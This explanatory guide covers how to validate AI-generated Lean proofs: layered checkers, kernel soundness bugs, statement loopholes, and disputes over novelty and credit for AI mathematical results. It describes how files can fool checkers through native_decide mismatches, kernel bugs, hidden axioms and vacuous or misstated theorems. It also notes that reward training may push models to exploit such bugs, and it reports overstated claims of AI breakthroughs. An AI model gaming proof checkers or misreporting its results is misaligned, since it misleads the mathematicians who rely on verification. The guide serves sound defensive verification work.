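Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the reader or the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For a file of that kind, a cautious person could work in this order:

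1. Build the project in a clean, disposable environment, such as a virtual machine that holds nothing private. Use the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that the project names, since the same text can mean something different under another version. If the Lean version is old, look up which bugs later releases fixed. The command `lake build` should finish without errors or warnings. This basic test is worth doing because some people post files they have never built. In July 2025 Lean users examined a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture and found 32 errors once they had repaired its imports, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions. One of its first steps required 2 to be at most 3/2.

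2. Search every file in the project for `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file that contains it and gives only a warning. The blue double ticks that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem aren't enough, because they also appear when the theorem depends on an unfinished lemma somewhere else.

3. List the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms no_such_party` lists every axiom behind the party theorem, including those its lemmas use. Three are standard. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when one groups objects by a relation. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing.

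4. Replay the compiled proof. The program lean4checker reads the proofs that Lean saved during the build and puts them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that someone slipped into Lean's records without a kernel check.

5. Compare the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, using Lean's *Comparator*. The checker writes the statement and its definitions in one file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and puts the untrusted proof in another. Comparator compiles both inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer. It then checks that the two statements match, along with every definition behind them, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator would catch the change from 3 to 7 in the party file, which would pass all the earlier steps.

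Comparator should run on a different machine from the disposable one used in the first step. Its guarantee applies only if nobody has already compiled the untrusted file on the machine running Comparator, because the file's code could have altered the trusted statement.

A text search is a weak test for `sorry`. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Lean user Niels Voss reported that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were invalid because of a bug in Lean 4.9.0. When the command `apply?` failed to find a proof, Lean sometimes inserted a `sorry` by itself and gave no warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the problem.

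The axiom list can also miss an invalid proof. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows, and `#print axioms` did not flag it. Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. Replaying the proof deals with both problems.

An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a trusted statement, but it works on compiled files, and users must set up the sandbox themselves. According to Rute, it trusts any files that the submission imports. In January 2026, Lean users discussed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify had accepted (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

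| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A clean build | The file compiles and the proof looks complete | A missing proof in another file, or an added axiom |
| `#print axioms` | Missing proofs anywhere, added axioms, trust in compiled code | Theorems that never went through the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that never went through the kernel | Changed definitions, and deliberately malformed compiled files |
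| SafeVerify | Statements that differ from a trusted copy | Problems in imported files |
| Comparator | Changed definitions, and malicious code during the build | A bug in the kernel, or a mistake in the trusted statement |
| Comparator with a second kernel | A bug in only one of the kernels | Separate bugs in both, or a mistake in the trusted statement |

It makes sense to go straight to Comparator when checking a model's proof of an open problem. In February 2026, Hatfield (2026) described checking AI-generated proofs with a search for 19 banned words and a list of axioms. Johan Commelin, another Lean user, replied that Comparator was the recommended method. The tool was new and little used at the end of 2025, but by November 2026 recent versions of Lean included it.

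Comparator can also reject a valid proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Rute mentioned that similar tools sometimes fail a submission over tiny differences in how someone typed the statement. Eric Wieser added that even identical text can produce different results in different files. After a rejection, it is worth finding out which test failed before calling the proof wrong.

### Added axioms and compiled code

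A proof with an added axiom can still be useful. An author may assume a published theorem that would take months to write in Lean, and the file then proves that the conjecture follows from that theorem. Rute warns that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Readers should check exactly what each axiom assumes, because one that restates the conjecture would make the proof trivial.

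Proofs that rely on compiled code are harder to judge. Lean's kernel normally carries out calculations itself, which is slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. If the compiled code disagrees with Lean's logical definitions, someone can use the difference to prove any statement, even a false one.

The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It found that Lean had two conflicting versions of a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The company's file used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this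 contradiction. Lean's editor showed the blue ticks, but the axiom list revealed the trick because it contained a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the three standard ones.

The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed it within five days, but other functions could have the same kind of mismatch. The kernel itself worked correctly, because the file required it to accept the compiled answer.

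The name of this axiom has varied between versions of Lean. The Lean Language Reference calls it `Lean.trustCompiler`, while *FrontierMath Erdős* calls it `Lean.ofReduceBool`. It is therefore safer to check that the list contains only the three standard axioms than to search for a particular name.

Proofs that rely on compiled code can still be right. In July 2025 the company Harmonic released Lean proofs of Olympiad problems. The proofs used `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and found them acceptable, though a bit scary. lean4checker and Comparator can't check such steps, so a proof that avoids them is much easier to accept for a reader who doesn't know the author.

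### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to prove the conjecture false. Kumar had made the file with help from AI, and it contained no `sorry`.

The file exploited a bug in the kernel. skybrian quotes the Lean team's explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Some definitions in Lean build one data type inside another. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, the kernel dropped the parameter while processing the definition and never checked it. Kumar's file put an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean's elaborator would have caught the error, but the file sent the definition directly to the kernel.

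Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) says the bug could defeat even Comparator, because Comparator relies on the same kernel.

A second kernel should have been the safeguard. Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. The developers also run a public arena where anyone can submit a kernel, since disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Writing a second kernel can also expose bugs. Voss's list includes a bug that Mario Carneiro found in Lean's kernel in May 2025 while developing lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the project's more ambitious aim of proving the kernel correct, and reports such a proof for parts of it.

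But Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. That program did check the parameter that Lean skipped, but an unrelated bug let the invalid expression through. nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. A kernel in another language is therefore a good safeguard only if its programmers wrote the difficult parts independently and the copy is up to date.

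Other bugs turned up in the same weeks. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't affect Comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) lists 12 kernel changes, two of which fixed bugs that could have let a false proof through Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. One was Kumar's, and the other involved how Lean sorts types into levels. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

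These bugs are a small risk for proofs written in good faith. Kumar's bug required a deliberately malformed definition that ordinary Lean code could not have produced, so a mathematician or model working normally would be very unlikely to trigger it. The risk is greater when developers train a model by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, because the training may reward finding a bug as much as finding a proof.

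Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts one that passes Comparator and experienced Lean users who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A proof of the wrong statement counts too. Max expects models to become very good at cheating because their developers train them on Lean. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, agrees that models will try to cheat and that more kernel bugs will surface, but thinks the cheating will be easy to spot. Code that tampers with Lean has to call a small number of distinctive functions, and tricks tend to fail when someone inspects them in a different way. For instance, writing out Kumar's malformed definition as ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

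Thomas also describes a practical safeguard in which Comparator exports the proof to a plain data file. The file contains the terms but no code that can run, so anyone can inspect it safely or give it to another kernel. People can also keep the file and recheck an important proof after someone finds a new kernel bug. The recheck will fail if the proof depended on the bug, though a real proof should pass again.

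### Guidance for Erdős problems

Contributors to the Erdős problems website, which has had to deal with many AI-generated proofs, have written guidance on how much to trust such proofs. Tao recommended this guidance more widely in February 2026, just before the First Proof project published its solutions. He said that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when people use Lean correctly, but that if an AI wrote the Lean code without supervision from a Lean expert, the resulting certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". The proof may use extra axioms or malicious code, which the procedure above is meant to catch. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the model prove it on a technicality, which no proof checker can detect.

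The guidance also warns about suspiciously short proofs. If a problem has resisted specialists for decades and the Lean proof takes ten lines, the most likely explanation is a loophole in the statement. For example, the file may deal only with an empty graph, which the conjecture's author never meant to include. Short proofs can be valid, especially when they consist of a counterexample, as with the Jacobian conjecture. A short proof is quick to read, and its final step usually shows whether it uses a real idea or a loophole.

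Thomas thinks people can audit a small Lean file well, but worries about a trick hidden in a very large one, since a model can easily write 100 million lines. Nobody can check a file that long by reading it, so the choice of checkers matters much more.

### How benchmarks check thousands of lines automatically

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős accepts a solution only if it passes Comparator. The model and Comparator run in separate isolated environments, neither with internet access. Only the Lean source of the model's solution leaves its environment, and Comparator compiles that source with clean copies of everything else, so the model could alter its own copy of Mathlib or of the conjecture without affecting the check.

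To solve a problem, the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. This rules out a trick that works when the solver has to fill in a definition. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the solver has to fill in an answer and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The problem's author wants "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its developers say another reviewer, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

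The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, one of the 65 problems behind the benchmark's 68 conjectures, would have had this weakness in its original form. It asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three separate conjectures, one for each number, so there is no answer to fill in.

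lean-eval is a public leaderboard run by the organisation that develops Lean. Its problems include well-known theorems, such as John Milnor's discovery of an unusual seven-dimensional sphere, and some open problems. On the Lean leaderboard's page, each problem is a formal statement with `sorry` where the proof should go. Outside participants send in solutions, and the checking works as follows:

1. The organisers write the statement in a file called `Challenge.lean`, which solvers may not change.
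2. The solver writes the proof in `Submission.lean` and can add other files of lemmas.
3. A fixed file called `Solution.lean` connects the two, so that Comparator checks the solver's theorem against the official statement.
4. Comparator runs the proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda, and the solution counts only if both accept it.

As of November 2026, the Lean instructions for the benchmark allow two versions of Lean and fix the matching version of Mathlib for each. The record of every result includes the Lean version and the exact edition of the problem set, so anyone with the solution can repeat the check. Solvers may keep their code private, however, so the solution isn't always available.

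Requiring both kernels is stricter than the rule in the FrontierMath Erdős paper, which names only Lean's own kernel. It is the better choice after the events of July 2026, and it adds little work because recent versions of Lean include nanoda. Some lean-eval problems leave definitions blank for the solver to fill in. In one, the solver must define the Jacobian of a curve, an object from algebraic geometry that is unrelated to the Jacobian conjecture except that both are named after the same mathematician. The solver must also prove several properties that the object should have, which makes it harder to get a trick definition accepted.

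### What a clean result establishes

When Comparator and an up-to-date second kernel both accept a proof, and the list of axioms contains only the standard three, the formal statement follows from those axioms. Nobody needs to trust the model or the person who sent the file, or to understand the proof. But the result applies only to the exact text of the statement and its definitions, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the conjecture. In the party file, the checkers would accept a 7 as readily as a 3 if the trusted copy also contained the 7.

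## Checking that the Lean statement is the conjecture

Lean's kernel can't check statement fidelity, which is whether a formal statement matches the conjecture it is named after. Readers can't rely on the names in a file either, because an author can call a definition `IsConnected` and give it any meaning.

### Three ways a statement can drift

Sometimes nothing satisfies the hypotheses. By the party theorem, no graph on seven points has degree 3 everywhere, so a theorem that starts by assuming such a graph can end with anything:

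```lean
theorem nonsense (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 7)) [DecidableRel G.Adj]
    (h : ∀ v, G.degree v = 3) : 1 = 2 :=
  (no_such_party G h).elim
```

Lean accepts this without `sorry` or extra axioms. The theorem shows only that 1 would equal 2 if such a graph existed. With a famous conjecture in place of `1 = 2`, the file would look like a breakthrough. The assumption is harder to spot when it is in a `variable` line far above the theorem. Jason Rute mentions inconsistent variables of this kind in the Zulip Chat Archive, though he said in December 2025 that such tricks had been rare so far. The command `#check @nonsense` prints the full statement, including anything from a `variable` line.

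A definition can also be looser or stricter than the usual one. For example, a finite connected graph is a single cycle if every vertex has degree 2, but the meaning of this theorem depends on the definition of "connected".

| "Connected" means | Graphs with all degrees 2 that qualify | The theorem becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A path joins every two points (the usual meaning) | Single loops | True, as intended |
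| Every point has at least one edge | Single loops, and also two separate triangles | False |
| Every two points share an edge | Only the triangle | True but nearly empty |

A model could "disprove" a true theorem with the looser definition, or "prove" a hard conjecture with the stricter one by checking a single graph. The definitions can differ from the usual ones as long as the result still holds for the published statement. A proof can use looser hypotheses than the published ones, because it then covers more cases than necessary. A counterexample can use stricter hypotheses, because an object that meets them also meets the usual ones.

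Lean's conventions are a third source of drift. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The number of independent loops in a connected graph with n points and m edges is m − n + 1. A path through three points has two edges and no loops, but the formula gives different answers for natural numbers (ℕ) and integers (ℤ):

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 + 1 = 1 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℤ) - 3 + 1 = 0 := by norm_num
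```

Anyone who writes the formula with natural numbers gets a loop that isn't there. Writing it as m + 1 − n avoids the problem. Functions in Lean also need a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets division by zero equal to zero. Its statement of the Riemann hypothesis shows how careful authors deal with this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
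    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it one. The condition `s ≠ 1` keeps this arbitrary value from affecting the hypothesis.

### When the published problem has the flaw

A Lean file can accurately formalize the wrong statement. In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean.

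The problem is to find which whole numbers are sums of entries from a list that combines the powers of several numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each entry at most once. If the powers start at 1, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and the problem is easy. No entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, so a known result called Brown's criterion implies that every whole number is such a sum.

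Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder question in a 1996 paper. Their version leaves out the 1s, so the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum gives 1, 2, 5 or 6. The question is whether only finitely many numbers are missing. This version also needs a condition on common factors, because powers of 2 without the 1 produce only even sums. Erdős stated the problem in three papers and, according to a comment by Terence Tao quoted on Hacker News, left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle had the easier wording, and Alexeev himself said it had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. He accepted a plan to keep the problem open with a corrected statement.

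Erdős Problem 728 had a different loophole. For small positive constants C and ε, it asks for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b at least εn, such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!  and  a + b > n + C log n.

Setting a equal to n makes the two products identical. For example, if n = 10, a = 10 and b = 5, both products are 10! × 5!, and a + b = 15 exceeds 10 + C log 10 when C is small. Every larger n works the same way, so the question as worded is trivial and had to be changed before a solution could count. Requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n rules out a = n.

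In the Hacker News discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, one commenter asked how to verify that the Lean specification encoded the problem correctly. Another replied that writing it formally looked like homework for an introductory class. The translation probably is that easy, and even the subtraction in a + b − n is harmless, because the second condition forces a + b to be larger than n. But a correct translation would still have kept the loophole in the published sentence.

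These two flaws made the problems easy, which is a warning sign, but the misstated version of Erdős Problem 75 was nontrivial. Feng and colleagues report in Appendix A of their paper on Aletheia that the agent solved it correctly, and that outside experts then recognised it as the wrong problem. Bloom's website had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the question there. Comparing a formal statement with the website, or even with the original paper, would not have revealed the error.

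Aletheia's more common misreadings of technical terms arose because it had not been given the conventions of Bloom's site. For instance, it confused additive convolution with Dirichlet convolution. At n = 6, additive convolution sums over the five ordered pairs of positive integers that add to 6 (1 + 5, 2 + 4 and so on), while Dirichlet convolution sums over the four ordered pairs that multiply to 6.

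### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the rotations of a square. Each group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups often have the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group with two properties, ICC and Kazhdan's property (T), never shares its algebra with a different group.

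On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof, one of ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and that the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step was verified. J. L. Nielsen objected that the 37,000 lines of Lean for the Connes result used the wrong definitions, and disputed that OpenAI's groups are ICC and have property (T).

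The absence of `sorry` doesn't answer Nielsen's objection, because a file with bad definitions can also compile without `sorry`. The same model wrote the argument and its formal version, so one misunderstanding could have affected both. But the objection includes two claims, one about the Lean file and one about the groups, and the evidence on each is different.

The strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 illustrate the idea behind OpenAI's groups. Adding them as binary numbers and dropping any overflow gives 01 + 01 = 10. Adding them bit by bit without carrying gives 01 + 01 = 00. The two groups are different because, starting from 00, it takes four additions of 01 to return to 00 in the first and two in the second. They still have the same von Neumann algebra, which is the functions on four points. OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* describes an infinite version of this pair, in which a third group,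 K, acts on both groups in the same way. K has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so including it doesn't obscure the difference between two additions and four.

It is difficult to keep ICC and property (T) at the same time. According to the walkthrough, property (T) is the most delicate remaining issue, since adding an infinite commutative group to K can destroy it. The proof uses lists of four polynomials. Seven eighths of these lists are "primitive", meaning roughly that their entries have no common factor, and at least a quarter detect any given departure from the trivial case. Therefore at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 of the lists do both, which is at least a seventh of the primitive ones. The proof needs this fixed share. With lists of three polynomials, a quarter would not be primitive, and the bound would drop to zero.

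OpenAI released the walkthroughs with the results, so this is its original case for the groups, not a reply to Nielsen. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) is better evidence from outside OpenAI. It disproves the same conjecture with different groups. Zhou found the construction mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, and had a draft by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. The paper also summarises OpenAI's construction and describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T).

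*Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives a third counterexample, and its disputed properties are much easier to check. One of its two groups combines the four-dimensional integer grid with a group of integer matrices, and is a standard textbook example of a group with property (T). The other group shares a large subgroup with it (one of finite index), so it has property (T) too.

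Connes's original conjecture is therefore false, whatever OpenAI's Lean file contains, and MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists it as disproved. Nielsen's claim about the groups looks wrong, but other people's counterexamples can't settle the claim about the Lean definitions. Since this is a disproof, only definitions that are too loose would be a problem, and testing a few small cases can expose many of those.

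| Definition | Should accept | Should reject | Mistake exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC: an infinite group in which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates | Rearrangements of the whole numbers that move only finitely many of them | The group with one element | Leaving out "infinite group" |
| Property (T) | Every finite group | The integers under addition | Considering only finite-dimensional spaces |
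| Same von Neumann algebra | The two groups of two-bit strings | Rotations of a hexagon and rearrangements of three objects | Comparing only the size of the algebras and ignoring multiplication |

(The conjugates of g are the elements $hgh^{-1}$, for every h in the group.)

The row for property (T) needs some explanation. Suppose a group acts on a space by transformations that preserve length, and any finite set of its elements moves some unit vector by as little as one likes. If the group has property (T), it must leave some nonzero vector fixed. The integers don't have this property. They act on infinite sequences by shifting them, and shifting a unit vector with 200 equal entries and zeros elsewhere by one place moves it only 0.1. Longer blocks move even less, but no nonzero vector of finite length stays fixed. In a finite-dimensional space, if some unit vectors move by as little as one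 likes, then there is always one that doesn't move at all, so a definition restricted to such spaces would accept every group.

If OpenAI's definitions failed one of these tests, its Lean certificate would no longer support the disproof, which would then depend on the prose proof alone. A critic can demonstrate such a failure in a few lines by naming a group that the definition misclassifies.

Lean aside, the announcement also needs qualifying, because none of these counterexamples disproves a narrower version of the conjecture. Zhou explains that specialists had come to see the original as too broad, and that Cyril Houdayer formulated the narrower version about higher-rank lattices, the groups that first motivated Connes.

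### A procedure for checking the statement

1. **Read only the statement and its definitions.** Print the full theorem and follow every unfamiliar name until you reach Mathlib. Cover the comments, write what the code means in ordinary language, and only then compare it with the source, one condition at a time. A good project makes this easy. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, describes a template that keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory called Specs and checks the proofs against them automatically. Rute recommends such files even to people who don't use Comparator, because they fix the target in advance.

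2. **Prove simple facts that should hold.** Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is complicated, but the library also proves that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that its value at 2 is π²/6. A definition with a serious mistake would be unlikely to pass both tests. If an easy fact turns out to be unprovable, the definition is probably wrong.

3. **Test known examples and non-examples.** Find at least one object that satisfies all the hypotheses together, which rules out the seven-point trick. Then try the smallest cases, such as zero, the empty graph and the group with one element, and the cases where two variables are equal. Setting a = n is enough to expose Problem 728.

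4. **Compare independent formalisations.** Ask someone who hasn't seen the file to write the conjecture in Lean from the published source, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. The kernel can check that proof. If the versions differ, the failed attempt usually shows where. For the unit distance conjecture, a Lean project on Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, proves that some sets of n points have more than $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ unit distances, whatever the constant C. That is exactly the negation of what Erdős conjectured. The version on the lean-eval leaderboard asks for $n^{1+\delta}$ with a fixed δ, which is stronger because C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Both statements refute Erdős, and the project's page points out that its own is the weaker one.

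5. **Have a specialist sign the statement.** The specialist should know the problem's history, since the missing hypothesis in Problem 124 was in a different paper. Ask whether proving this exact text would settle the problem as people in the field understand it. Record the answer with the file and the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a later edit to one definition would make the signature worthless.

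The comparison in the fourth step is weaker if both authors start from the same website, because both will inherit its errors.

A Lean file can pass all five steps and still differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check provides no evidence for the argument in the paper.

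### How much work this takes

Checking the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof because the statement is much shorter. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes three lines, while Levent Alpöge's proof takes 17 million. The reader can ignore every lemma that serves only the proof, and can stop at Mathlib definitions that many other people have used and tested. Lean specialists could therefore confirm the Riemann proof within a day. A self-described physics graduate student kept insisting that the code didn't prove the hypothesis, but *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) reports that, as far as the experts are concerned, everything has held up.

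Checking takes more work when a conjecture needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. The file's author then has to define them, sometimes in several layers, and a mistake in an early definition can change the meaning of everything that depends on it. This problem is more likely in fields such as operator algebras, where Connes's conjecture belongs, than in elementary number theory.

Checking a statement can take even longer when its source is unclear. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the Aletheia project was finding out whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. Some of the flaws in the problems' wording were very subtle. A Lean proof would not have shortened that work, since the difficulty was deciding what Erdős had meant.

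An unrequested theorem may not correspond to any published conjecture. The formal statement then has to match the sentence announcing the result. For the circuit bound in OpenAI's matrix paper, whose last part Lean has not checked, a formal statement would at least have to specify whether n is the number of items or bits.

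## Checking whether the result is new and where it came from

A correct proof of the right statement may still say little about a model's ability to discover mathematics, because someone may have found the solution years earlier. Erdős Problem 397 concerns the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the nth number, B(n), counts the ways to choose n objects from 2n. It asks whether only finitely many products of these numbers equal another such product made from entirely different ones. The answer is no. For every whole number a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

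B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1).

When a is 2, for example, 6 × 924 × B(49) equals 20 × 70 × B(50).

Aletheia solved this problem in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved it again soon afterwards. The problem was later found to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning log and concluded that it had not copied the published solution directly, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the idea during training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Lean can't detect it, because a copied proof compiles as well as an original one.

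### Ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom himself didn't know of a solution.

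Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave a more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list the ten as previously published solutions and describe the partial progress, now on ten other problems, as existing literature too. They explain that GPT-5's search was useful because Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that had already been solved. But "found solutions" can mean either finding a proof in the literature or inventing one, which are different skills.

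Later projects had the same difficulty even when they looked for it. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions by Aletheia, but further searches and questions to outside experts reduced the number to five. None of the four was dropped because of a mathematical error. Terence Tao's wiki of AI work on Erdős problems now has separate categories for such cases. According to *From Solvers to Research*, it lists about 25 results for which comparable literature was found only afterwards, nearly 40 that built on literature known beforehand, and about 80 literature searches.

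Mathematicians rarely duplicate each other's published work this often. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had written them. The answer to Problem 1089, for example, is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

### New theorems with old steps

A theorem can be new even though its main idea isn't. In its August 2026 announcement of ten results from its Astra model, OpenAI originally said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists objected to this description of two of the results.

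One result improves the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented this argument as its own in its paper. Miller accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others" and thought the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

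The other result is the first example of a group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that finite rearrangements can't imitate it closely. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he criticized the company's publicity for leaving them out. Miller's complaint matters more for judging the model, because someone who read only the paper would credit Astra with a ten-year-old argument.

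OpenAI changed the announcement and promised small updates to the paper. The revised announcement describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, "a long-standing open problem", and no longer mentions a decade without progress. Neither complaint disputes that the final theorems are new.

For the cycle double cover conjecture, it is possible to see exactly how much the older work supplied. Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, confirms that OpenAI's proof is correct, but Bloom traced its core ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. That paper uses the same three-bit edge labels to cover every edge exactly four times:

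1. Choose one or more of the three bit positions. There are seven ways to do this.
2. For each choice, collect the edges whose labels have an odd number of 1s in those positions. The labels at each vertex add up to 000, so an even number of these edges meet there, and the collection splits into loops.
3. Count how often an edge appears. The label 110 has an odd number of 1s in the first position, the second, the first and third together, and the second and third together. That makes four of the seven collections, and every other label except 000 also gives four.

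OpenAI's model had to get from four to two, and did so by choosing a suitable shift at each vertex. The introduction to OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* cites the people who posed the conjecture and a survey by Jaeger, but The Decoder quotes Bloom's complaint that the paper never mentions the 1983 work. Bloom doubted that the model had invented the strategy independently, because such models usually start by searching for and reading all the related papers. The prompt forbade the model to look up whether anyone had solved the conjecture, but that rule didn't cover reading about partial results.

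### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The most serious dispute about where a proof came from involves unpublished work. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B ask for a proof that this never happens, while C and D ask for an example in which it does and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

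Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years developing a way to use that force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into a "cascade" that blows up. By 2023 the method worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was not smooth.

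Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on this approach for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and a related system on August 15, 2026, and confirmed it in Lean on August 22. They planned to rewrite the proof before publishing it, and had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

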